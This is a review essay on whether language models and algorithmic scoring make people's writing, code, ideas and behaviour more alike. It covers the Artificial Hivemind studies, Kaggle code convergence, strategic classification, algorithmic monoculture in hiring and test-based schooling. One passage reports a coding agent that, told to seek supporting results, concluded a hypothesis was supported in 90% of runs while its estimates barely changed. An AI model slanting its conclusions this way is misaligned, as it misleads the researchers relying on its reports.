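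Training on people's preferences can narrow the answers further. Developers typically train the model to maximise the average score its answers receive, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If "river" scores one point more than the other two words and β is 0.5, its probability rises from 60% to 92%.

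If all three words had the same score, this training would not change the mix. But the scoring model that stands in for human raters may prefer one of several answers that people like equally. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. The scoring models agreed less well with people when comparing answers that people had rated about equally. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites direct evidence from Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that preference training produced less varied output than training a model to imitate example answers.

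### How alike are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues asked each model they tested 100 open-ended questions based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers to each question. They discuss 25 of the models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

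Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each question. For 79% of the model-question pairs, those answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The researchers list possible causes, including shared training data and preference training, but do not test them.

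A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief who steals hours. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models repeat themselves more than the shared question explains, but by much less than the comparison with random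 pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers had seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and found a river in 90% and weaving in 3%. Of 750 answers from 15 other models, 81% had a river. The answers were therefore concentrated on one metaphor rather than two. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

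A river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither paper measures how often people would use it. If four in five people would, the models are only imitating them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of their human participants' answers.

Users can also ask for something less obvious. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

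### Experiments with human writers

People can change or reject a model's first answer, so similar answers don't necessarily lead to similar finished work. Doshi and Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had access to AI.

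Stories by people who could get five ideas from an AI assistant scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. Usefulness covered things like how suitable the story was for its readers and how publishable it was. For people who could get one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had done badly on a separate creativity test gained most, while those who had done best gained little.

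The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. Access to one AI-generated idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both effects are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among people who wrote alone. Stories can be rated more novel and still be more alike, because each rater read only six of them and could not see how many other writers had used a similar idea.

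(The experiment also shows why a baseline matters. Stories by people who wrote alone had an average similarity of 83 to an AI idea on the same topic that they had never seen. Access to AI raised this by about four points.)

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied autocomplete suggestions. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key.

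The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same subject was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity also rose within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The suggestions shifted Indians' writing towards the way Americans write unaided more than they shifted Americans' writing towards Indians'.

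Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 91% on texts written without suggestions to 84% on those written with them. On the emails alone it fell from 83% to 60%, and always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions. The writers therefore became more alike, and their nationality became harder to predict from what they wrote.

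The main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although they come from 118 people, so its tiny p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some of the similarity is also in words that the participants accepted but did not write, because the software supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' assisted texts and 42% in the Americans'.

The suggestions seem to have affected how people wrote about a topic more than which topic they chose. The first festival the software suggested was always Christmas, but Indians were about as likely to write about Christmas with suggestions (five of 36, or 14%) as without them (three of 24, or 13%). However, Indians who described Diwali with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, and to leave out the religious rituals that others described. Indians with suggestions also each used a wider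 range of words, which brought their vocabulary closer to the Americans'.

### Wording and ideas

People's wording and ideas can vary independently. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that research on AI and homogenisation has rarely separated the two. He accepts that wording is converging, citing Sourati and colleagues (2026), who found that writing styles have become less varied in social media, news and scientific papers since the release of ChatGPT. But he objects to treating this as evidence that people are thinking alike.

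Computer code makes the distinction easier to measure. Suppose two programmers write programs that predict house prices by different methods. Each program contains 20 distinct words, of which 18 deal with routine jobs such as loading data and two specify the method. At first the programs share six routine words out of 34 distinct words across the two, an overlap of 18%. After both programmers start using an AI assistant for the routine parts, the programs share 15 words out of 25, or 60%. The literal overlap has more than tripled, although the methods are as different as before.

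Burtch analysed 61,565 programs that people had submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026. To measure literal syntax, he counted words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those that few programs contain. To measure approach, he used Voyage, an embedding model trained to find code that does a similar job.

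He checked both measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. Voyage placed programs close together if they used the same method, even with different variable names, while the word-based measure did so if they used the same names, even with different methods.

For each contest, he then calculated the average distance between programs and the number of independent directions in which they varied (their "effective rank"). The table shows how the monthly trend in each measure changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

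| Variety within a contest | Estimated level at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, syntax | 0.777 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Average distance, approach | 0.556 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Effective rank, syntax | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Effective rank, approach | 25.2 | +0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

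A researcher who measured syntax would conclude that AI is making programmers more alike, while one who measured approach would find no sign of it. The results for average distance don't establish that the two measures differ, because the interval for approach includes a fall as large as the one in syntax. The results for effective rank are more convincing, because even at the bottom of the interval, the trend for approach worsened by less than 0.1% of the starting level a month, compared with 0.5% for syntax.

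Two further checks support Burtch's conclusion. Among contestants who had been active before ChatGPT, syntax also converged while approach did not, so newcomers who rely on AI can't be the whole explanation. When he divided the code into parts, he found convergence mainly in variable names and in routine work such as loading data and drawing graphs, and none in calls to machine-learning algorithms.

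One result points the other way. Burtch estimated AI use in each contest from the style of the code comments. Where AI use was ten percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower for syntax and 0.009 lower for approach, and both differences were statistically significant. AI may therefore be narrowing approaches somewhat, though less than it narrows syntax.

Burtch attributes the pattern to the choices people leave to the assistant. One example is the random seed, a number programmers set so that others can reproduce a program's random steps. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among Kaggle programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by 1.2 points a month afterwards, reaching 92% in May 2026. (Burtch gives the later rate as 0.92, but in his table that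 is the increase in the rate.) Programmers who tell an assistant which algorithm to use rarely mention the seed, so the assistant fills in the usual one.

In this case people became both more alike and more predictable. When ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of these programs used 42, so the uncertainty about whether a given program would use it was 0.98 bits. By May 2026 that uncertainty had fallen to 0.41 bits. However, most programmers regard the choice of number as unimportant.

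Delegation also helps explain the writing experiments. The Indian participants in the autocomplete study mostly chose their own festival and let the software help describe it. Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for a story idea, and their stories became more similar to the ideas they received. This suggests that ideas also converge when people delegate coming up with them. It isn't proof, because embeddings of prose reflect wording as well as content. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity was only a modest guide to whether two answers expressed the same idea.

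Kaggle may also be unusually good at preserving variety, since contestants have a strong incentive to find something their rivals have missed. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where someone may want a bug fixed without caring how. Convergence may do harm even on Kaggle. In contests with more similar programs, scores fell further when the organisers moved from the public test data to the hidden data that decide the winners. This is a correlation, but one possible explanation is that many contestants relied on the same misleading pattern.

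### When AI adds variety

Some studies have found that AI increases variety. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked people to think of new uses for an object after seeing a set of example ideas. Some sets mixed AI ideas with human ones. Seeing AI ideas did not change the average creativity of people's own suggestions, but it made the suggestions more diverse.

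This doesn't necessarily contradict the story experiment. Doshi and Hauser gave writers an AI idea as a starting point, which may have replaced the idea they would have had themselves. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed AI ideas among other examples, so people had an extra source of inspiration that they could ignore.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested agents that plan an analysis, write the code and run it. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task 20 times each to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex produced an average of 18 estimates per run and Claude Code 53, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human one. They conclude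 that the agents equal or exceed the methodological diversity of human researchers.

The number of estimates per run measures individual diversity, though, and an agent could try the same 50 methods in every run. Some of the results suggest that the runs were more alike than the human teams. Both agents' plans implied between 14 and 21 combinations of outcomes and measures of immigration, while the human teams' plans implied between 4 and 21. Codex used ordinary least squares, the most common kind of regression, in 95% of its runs.

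Agents may also vary their methods and still reach the same conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%. If researchers all gave it that instruction, most would publish the same finding.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*) found that once the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion was available, visual art creators who used AI image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. They compare this to the board game Go, where people discovered new strategies after the release of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players.

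Novelty is different from variety, however. Suppose Go players divide evenly among four openings until a program shows that a fifth is better. If everyone switches, every player's opening would have been novel a few years earlier, but the variety of openings has fallen from 2 bits to zero. To test for homogenisation, a researcher would have to compare players with one another as well as with past players.

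### Does the effect outlast the tool?

Writers who accept AI suggestions may go back to their old style as soon as they turn the software off. The story and autocomplete experiments didn't test this, because neither asked participants to write again without AI. According to research that Burtch cites, scientific papers now contain more of the words that are especially common in language models' output, but scientists may have picked up those words themselves or used software to write the sentences.

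There is some evidence that AI affects people's own views and ideas. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views towards the opinions in its output. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, participants' own ideas were more diverse after they saw the examples. Both studies tested only short exposures, so neither shows what happens after years of daily use.

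A better test would randomly assign people to write with or without an assistant for several months, then have everyone write or speak without one. Researchers would need to supervise the final task, because participants might otherwise use an assistant. In the pilot by Schaeffer and colleagues, much of the supposedly human writing seemed to come from language models.

### Feedback between users and models

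If assistants change what people believe or write, the next generation of models may learn from those changes. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can fix a whole population on a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a new measurement, which contains random error, and combines all her measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates in a similar way.

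The weight a receiver gives an estimate depends on the source's confidence and the receiver's trust in that source. λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The AI's estimate already includes people's own earlier estimates, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

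Each trip around this loop multiplies the confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if this number is 1 or less, and that the group is certain to settle on a false value if it is above 1. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in each direction, the number is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. The first few measurements, including their errors, then count four times as much after every trip, and later measurements can never outweigh them.

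With 100 people, any trust above 0.1 in both directions meets this condition. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows, so the AI becomes more confident as it gains users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink in larger groups. If the AI averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the number is λ₂. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence.

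Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on subjects from a Reddit debating forum, such as the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and gave them the summary. The simulated people began in two camps on Ginsburg, but after 200 rounds almost all of them held nearly the same opinion. However, the researchers told them how much to trust the authority, and a single language model played all of them, so they may have been more inclined to agree than 100 real people would be.

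Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They compared the variety of concepts in users' messages before and after OpenAI released new versions of its GPT models. After some releases, the variety dropped suddenly and stayed lower. In other cases it rose over time. They suggest this may be because people were learning to use the models for more things.

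A gradual change in society doesn't easily explain a sudden drop at a release date. But the drop could reflect a change in who was using the chatbot or what they were using it for, and a request to a chatbot is not a direct record of what someone believes. Even if the new version did narrow its users' thinking, the loop also requires that it learned the ideas it was spreading from earlier users. The timing of a release can't show where a model's ideas came from.

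## Why do people change themselves to fit scores and categories?

People often don't notice how a feed or an AI assistant influences them. But when a university, a bank or an employer scores people, many of them know it and change what they do to get a better result. For example, a teenager may take up the violin to improve her university application and still dislike playing it. This strategic adaptation can make people more legible, and more alike on paper, without changing their tastes.

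### Strategic classification

The standard model comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. An institution publishes a rule, f, that accepts or rejects people according to their characteristics. A person with characteristics x can present different ones, x′, at a cost of c(x, x′). She chooses x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is what the decision is worth to her. If changing would leave her no better off, she stays as she is. In the original model, acceptance is always worth 1 and rejection −1. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) uses a version in which the size of the reward can vary.

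Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 70, passing is worth 10 units of effort to each candidate, and each extra point takes 1 unit. Five candidates would score 55, 62, 66, 69 and 74 without special preparation.

| Score without preparation | Cost of reaching 70 | Score presented |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 55 |
| 62 | 8 | 70 |
| 66 | 4 | 70 |
| 69 | 1 | 70 |
| 74 | 0 | 74 |

The candidate on 55 would have to put in 15 units of work for a pass worth 10, so she doesn't try. The candidate on 74 has already passed and gains nothing from more work. The other three all end up on exactly 70.

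If we pick one of the five candidates at random, the uncertainty about her score is 2.32 bits before anyone prepares and 1.37 bits afterwards. The scores are easier to guess because three quite different candidates now get 70, but for the same reason the examiners learn less from them.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Hardt and colleagues quote as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." They point out that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose pupils by how many books their parents owned, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

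People sometimes adapt to a score by improving at what it measures, rather than by gaming it. If the candidate on 66 gains four points by learning more chemistry, her new score of 70 is accurate. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) separates characteristics that make a person better qualified from those that only raise their score, and assumes that the qualifying characteristics take more effort to change. It also considers people who ask a language model where to put their effort. If thousands of applicants ask the same few models, they may well get similar advice and adapt in similar ways.

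An institution can allow for gaming by raising its standards. If examiners want to pass only people who would have scored above 70 without gaming, they can move the pass mark to 80. The candidate on 74 will game the exam to gain the extra 6 points, while the candidate on 69 would need 11 and gives up. The decisions are now correct, but the one qualified candidate has to game the exam for a pass that a score of 74 used to earn. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the expected cost to qualified people the "social burden" and proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any increase in the institution's accuracy increases this burden.

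### Looping effects and law school rankings

The exam candidates respond to the pass mark but don't come to see themselves differently. Farrell and Fourcade recount that the philosopher Ian Hacking used the word "interactive" for classifications that do change how people see themselves. People who know how an institution classifies them may grow into the description or dispute it. Officials and experts then adjust the categories to fit the new behaviour, and people respond again. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality. Patients learned from therapists and the media what the condition was supposed to look like, and both their symptoms and the psychiatrists' descriptions changed.

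Organisations also change to fit measures. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. The magazine's formula rewarded high entrance-test scores, so schools spent more of their scholarship money on applicants who had them. Some schools moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the formula left out at the time. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs so that the graduates would count as employed.

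The formula also included a survey in which academics and lawyers rated the reputations of schools they often knew little about. Earlier rankings influenced their answers, so the ranking helped to create the reputations it measured.

A ranking can put more pressure on people than a pass mark. The candidate on 74 could stop working once she had passed, but a school in tenth place can still be overtaken by the school in eleventh. A school with an unusual mission, such as giving a chance to students with poor test scores, ranks lower for it every year. Espeland and Sauder's evidence comes mainly from interviews, so it is better evidence of how schools responded than of how much more alike they became.

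### Adapting to feeds and AI buyers

Some people change their behaviour to suit a recommender, as parents do to suit a school's admissions rules. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built and 750 participants. In the first session, participants listened as they normally would. Before the second, the researchers gave them one of three descriptions of how the software learned people's tastes. Those told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time.

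To check whether participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, Cen and colleagues told only half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that people were trying to improve their own recommendations.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things in daily life. Some ignored songs or videos they liked because they feared being shown too many more like them. Others used a private browsing window or kept separate accounts for different moods. Someone who hides her guilty pleasures looks more consistent in her recorded activity than she is, so a recommender may predict her clicks well even though it has little information about her tastes.

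This kind of adaptation doesn't have to make people more alike. A loan applicant wants the bank to approve her whatever her finances, but a listener usually wants recommendations that fit her tastes, so she may exaggerate whatever sets her apart. Cen and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Haupt and colleagues (2023) in which users accentuate their differences from people with other tastes, with particular effects on minorities.

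People who make videos or write posts have more at stake, because a ranking can determine their income. Cen and colleagues cite a series of studies in which creators adapted the kind of content they made and how often they made it. But adapting is hard for people who don't understand how the ranking works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that many users find feeds unpredictable and struggle to adjust their posting to get the results they want.

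Sellers have begun to face AI systems that choose products for people. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers that gets much of its referral traffic from ChatGPT. They had GPT-5-mini select listings, as a shopping assistant might. Then they trained another model to predict those selections, once with the text of the listing and once without it. They call the average improvement in prediction from seeing the text, measured in bits, machine-usable information.

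This information rose by 0.143 bits after ChatGPT's release, over 40% of the largest possible increase. The effect weakened over the following year and grew again in late 2024, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could search live listings. A study with human readers found little or no change in how useful the listings were to them.

Frey and Ethayarajh argue that sellers' use of AI to write listings can't explain the rise. *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth, describes sellers debating on forums how to optimise for AI. There was almost no effect for art and collectibles, whose buyers tend to dislike signs of AI.

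The evidence is observational, however, and sellers may have copied successful listings without thinking about AI. GPT-5-mini didn't exist in 2022, so early sellers can't have been writing for it, although the result held for other models. The AI system's decisions became easier to predict from the text, but a listing can make a rejection more predictable as well as a sale. Frey and Ethayarajh found that listings with more machine-usable information had more reviews, a rough guide to sales, but only after ChatGPT's release. They did not set out to test whether the listings had become more alike.

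### When many institutions use the same model

In the exam example, the candidate on 55 gave up because reaching 70 would cost 15 and gain her only 10. If a second institution accepts the same exam, and passing is worth another 10 there, she can gain 20 for the same 15, so she will adapt. If the second institution instead set its own exam with the same costs, she would still give up on both. Sharing a measure can therefore increase the reward for fitting it. If the institutions are employers, though, a second job offer is worth less than the first, because she can take only one job.

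Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can make decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the one each firm would have used alone. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes it as a bottleneck, because the features that a shared system selects for become stricter requirements for many opportunities.

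*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of monoculture in practice. It uses records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in its database. Several positions could share a model. The company stored an applicant's results and reused them if she applied for another position within 330 days.

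The software rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of people who applied for ten positions from all ten. It rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision were independent and had that chance of rejection, these figures would be about 3% and less than 0.1%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rate for each position, and also found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than would be expected by chance.

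The excess at pymetrics could have arisen without a shared vendor, because some applicants may be weaker than others and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues respond to this objection with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants who heard back from nobody was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for everyone to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

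The company's models also didn't all accept the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models, and at least 52 of them accepted each applicant. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant needed 25 applications, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

Employers may not escape the problem by using language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them may have been a poor fit for every job. The share was considerably higher when all the firms used the same model. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) raises a similar concern about discrimination. Discrimination varies a great deal between human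 employers, but if language models share a bias, an applicant who suffers from it at one firm will probably suffer from it at the next.

These studies examine hiring decisions, not how applicants respond to them. People probably work harder to fit a pattern when more depends on it, but the studies don't test this.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture is as harmful as its critics believe. They point out that it doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If two firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. They also discuss benefits, citing a model from Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) in which a shared algorithm gets more applicants into their first-choice job and gives less of an advantage to people who can send many applications.

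They find arguments in both directions on gaming. Suppose an hour of studying raises an applicant's score by two points on any test, while an hour spent learning the tricks of one test raises her score on that test by five. If ten employers share a test, learning its tricks gains her more points with every employer than studying does. If each employer has its own test, learning the tricks of one gains her five points with that employer only, while studying gains her two points with all ten. Using different tests can therefore encourage genuine improvement.

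But an applicant who needs only one job might still choose one employer and learn the tricks of its test. The ten employers could also create a monoculture by agreeing to use the average of their ten tests. Learning the tricks of one test would then raise an applicant's average by only half a point, while studying would raise it by two. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the effect on gaming depends on how the shared system works. So knowing how many employers use a system isn't enough to predict how much people will distort themselves to score well on it.

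### Does machine learning need people to conform?

Farrell and Fourcade give a reason to expect less conformity in future. They call the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism", in contrast to the "high modernism" of the bureaucracies Scott describes. A bureaucracy's broad categories, such as married or single, leave out whatever doesn't fit, and machine learning leaves out much less. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and matches them to thousands of subgenres. A viewer with unusual habits doesn't have to pick a standard genre, and in principle her habits could lead the software to create a new category for people like her.

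If an institution can understand people as they are, it has less need to standardise them. Tax officials needed surnames to find people, but a company that recognises its customers by their phones doesn't need their names. Employers once needed every applicant to fill in the same form, but a language model can compare a form with a rambling letter. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, a reply to Farrell and Fourcade, describes this as the difference between standardising people and differentiating them by their individual attributes and behaviour.

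This is a strong objection to the idea that institutions must make people uniform to compare them. The pymetrics applicants, for instance, didn't have to describe themselves in standard terms, because the software assessed them by how they played games.

However, an institution that can understand all kinds of people may still reward only one kind. Finer categories reduce the pressure on people to be easy to record, but people still have an incentive to resemble whoever gets the job or the sale. Each pymetrics model favoured applicants who played like current employees, however precisely it recorded everyone else. The Etsy sellers' listings changed after language models appeared, even though those models can read almost any description.

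Fine-grained categories can also be wrong. Janeway notes that larger datasets contain more accidental correlations and make causes harder to identify. Farrell and Fourcade mention lenders who use the average battery level of a person's phone to estimate whether she will repay a loan. A careful borrower with an old phone might score badly, and if she found out why, she would have a reason to change her charging habits to suit the lender.

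### Hidden criteria

She probably won't find out. Farrell and Fourcade also argue that people can deliberately respond to a category only if they know about it, and that machine learning often sorts them into unnamed categories, tracks their reactions, and reclassifies them without their knowledge.

The experiment by Popowski and colleagues supports this. They showed 1,250 people a set of political posts in the order chosen by one of 25 ranking algorithms, without explaining the algorithm. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did little better than chance unless the algorithm followed a single idea that people recognised and applied in the same way as the algorithm did.

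Participants could predict a ranking by a large language model if it met all three conditions, but they failed with some algorithms that merely counted words, so complexity alone didn't make a ranking unpredictable. A typical feed is hard to conform to because it mixes several signals. But if a company tells a language model to promote "polite" posts, users can easily conform, even if nobody understands how the model works inside.

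People try to fit criteria even when the criteria are hidden. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is an unreliable defence against this, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to an effort to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* notes that people who guess wrongly may put effort into changing the wrong things. They still go to the trouble of adapting, but their guesses may differ, so they are less likely to end up alike.

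Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that a small mistake about a secret rule can have large effects. Suppose the examiners raise the pass mark to 80 to allow for gaming but keep it secret, and the candidates believe it is 79. The qualified candidate on 74 works her way up to 79, stops there and fails. So does everyone else whose unaided score is between 70 and 79. The rule was accurate when candidates knew it, but now it rejects most of those it was meant to pass.

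Secrecy can harm the institution, but Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which it made decisions more accurate. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy could be especially bad for applicants with few social connections, who can learn from fewer other people's results.

Farrell and Fourcade don't regard hidden categories as a gain for freedom. Until the 1970s, American lenders often judged people by race, sex or marital status, and they refused loans in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Redlining was visible on a map, so its victims knew they shared a grievance. After the law forbade these broad categories, lenders replaced them with individual credit scores, which are harder to challenge or organise against. A borrower who doesn't know that her phone's battery affects her loan won't change her habits to please the lender, but she can't object to it either.

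## Have tests and AI tools made students more alike?

Schools were standardising what students learn long before AI tools arrived. A shared syllabus and a common exam are meant to ensure that students at different schools learn the same things. To judge what AI has added, we need to know how much tests had already made students more alike.

### What test-based accountability changed

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became American law in January 2002, required states to test pupils every year and report whether each school was making "adequate yearly progress". The tests that mattered most were in reading and mathematics.

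No Child Left Behind (NCLB) applied to every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected group to compare. In *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012) instead compared states that already had similar systems with states that did not. If the law changed how teachers spent their time, the change should be larger in states where the pressure was new. They used a survey that had asked teachers, in several years, how many hours a week they spent on each subject.

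Dee and colleagues estimate that the law raised the share of core teaching time spent on maths and English by 3.6 percentage points (roughly 45 minutes a week), from about 74%. Science and social studies each lost just under two points, or about 14% of their previous time. Total time on the four subjects didn't change. They describe these effects as fairly modest. Most of the extra time went to English, although the law's measurable gains were in maths.

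District officials reported larger changes. In a survey published in 2006, 71% of districts had cut time for at least one elementary school subject to make room for reading and maths, and 22% had cut music and art, according to Chalkbeat's *NCLB taking a toll on arts and music education*. The Center on Education Policy, which ran the survey, later found that districts that increased time for English or maths did so by 43% on average. But that average excludes districts that changed nothing, and the survey had no comparison group.

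A narrower curriculum doesn't necessarily make students more alike. Suppose one school spends 70% of its core time on maths and English and another spends 80%. If both add 3.6 percentage points, pupils at both schools learn less science, but the schools differ as much as before. They would converge only if the first school added more. The estimates don't show this. Schools with many poor pupils already spent slightly more time on the two subjects, and their increase was, if anything, larger (4.2 points).

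There is better evidence that pupils' maths results converged. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, found gains among younger pupils, particularly those from disadvantaged backgrounds. Most people want this kind of similarity, since it means fewer children fall behind.

Teachers in three states also told researchers that they focused on "bubble kids", pupils whose scores were close to the pass mark. This is the strategic adaptation described in the previous section, but here teachers were adapting on their pupils' behalf.

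### How software marks essays

Automated essay scoring can put similar pressure on how students write. In the traditional method, people mark a sample of essays, and software measures features of each essay, such as its length, vocabulary variety and sentence complexity. The software finds the weights for these features that best reproduce the human marks, then uses them to mark new essays. It can do this fairly well without following an argument, because students who argue well also tend to have larger vocabularies. But a student who knows what the software measures can add long words without improving her argument.

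In 2014 Les Perelman, who had run a writing programme at MIT, worked with a group of students to build BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Commercial scoring software gave its essays high marks. The test exposed a weakness in the software of the time, but it didn't show how many real students were exploiting it.

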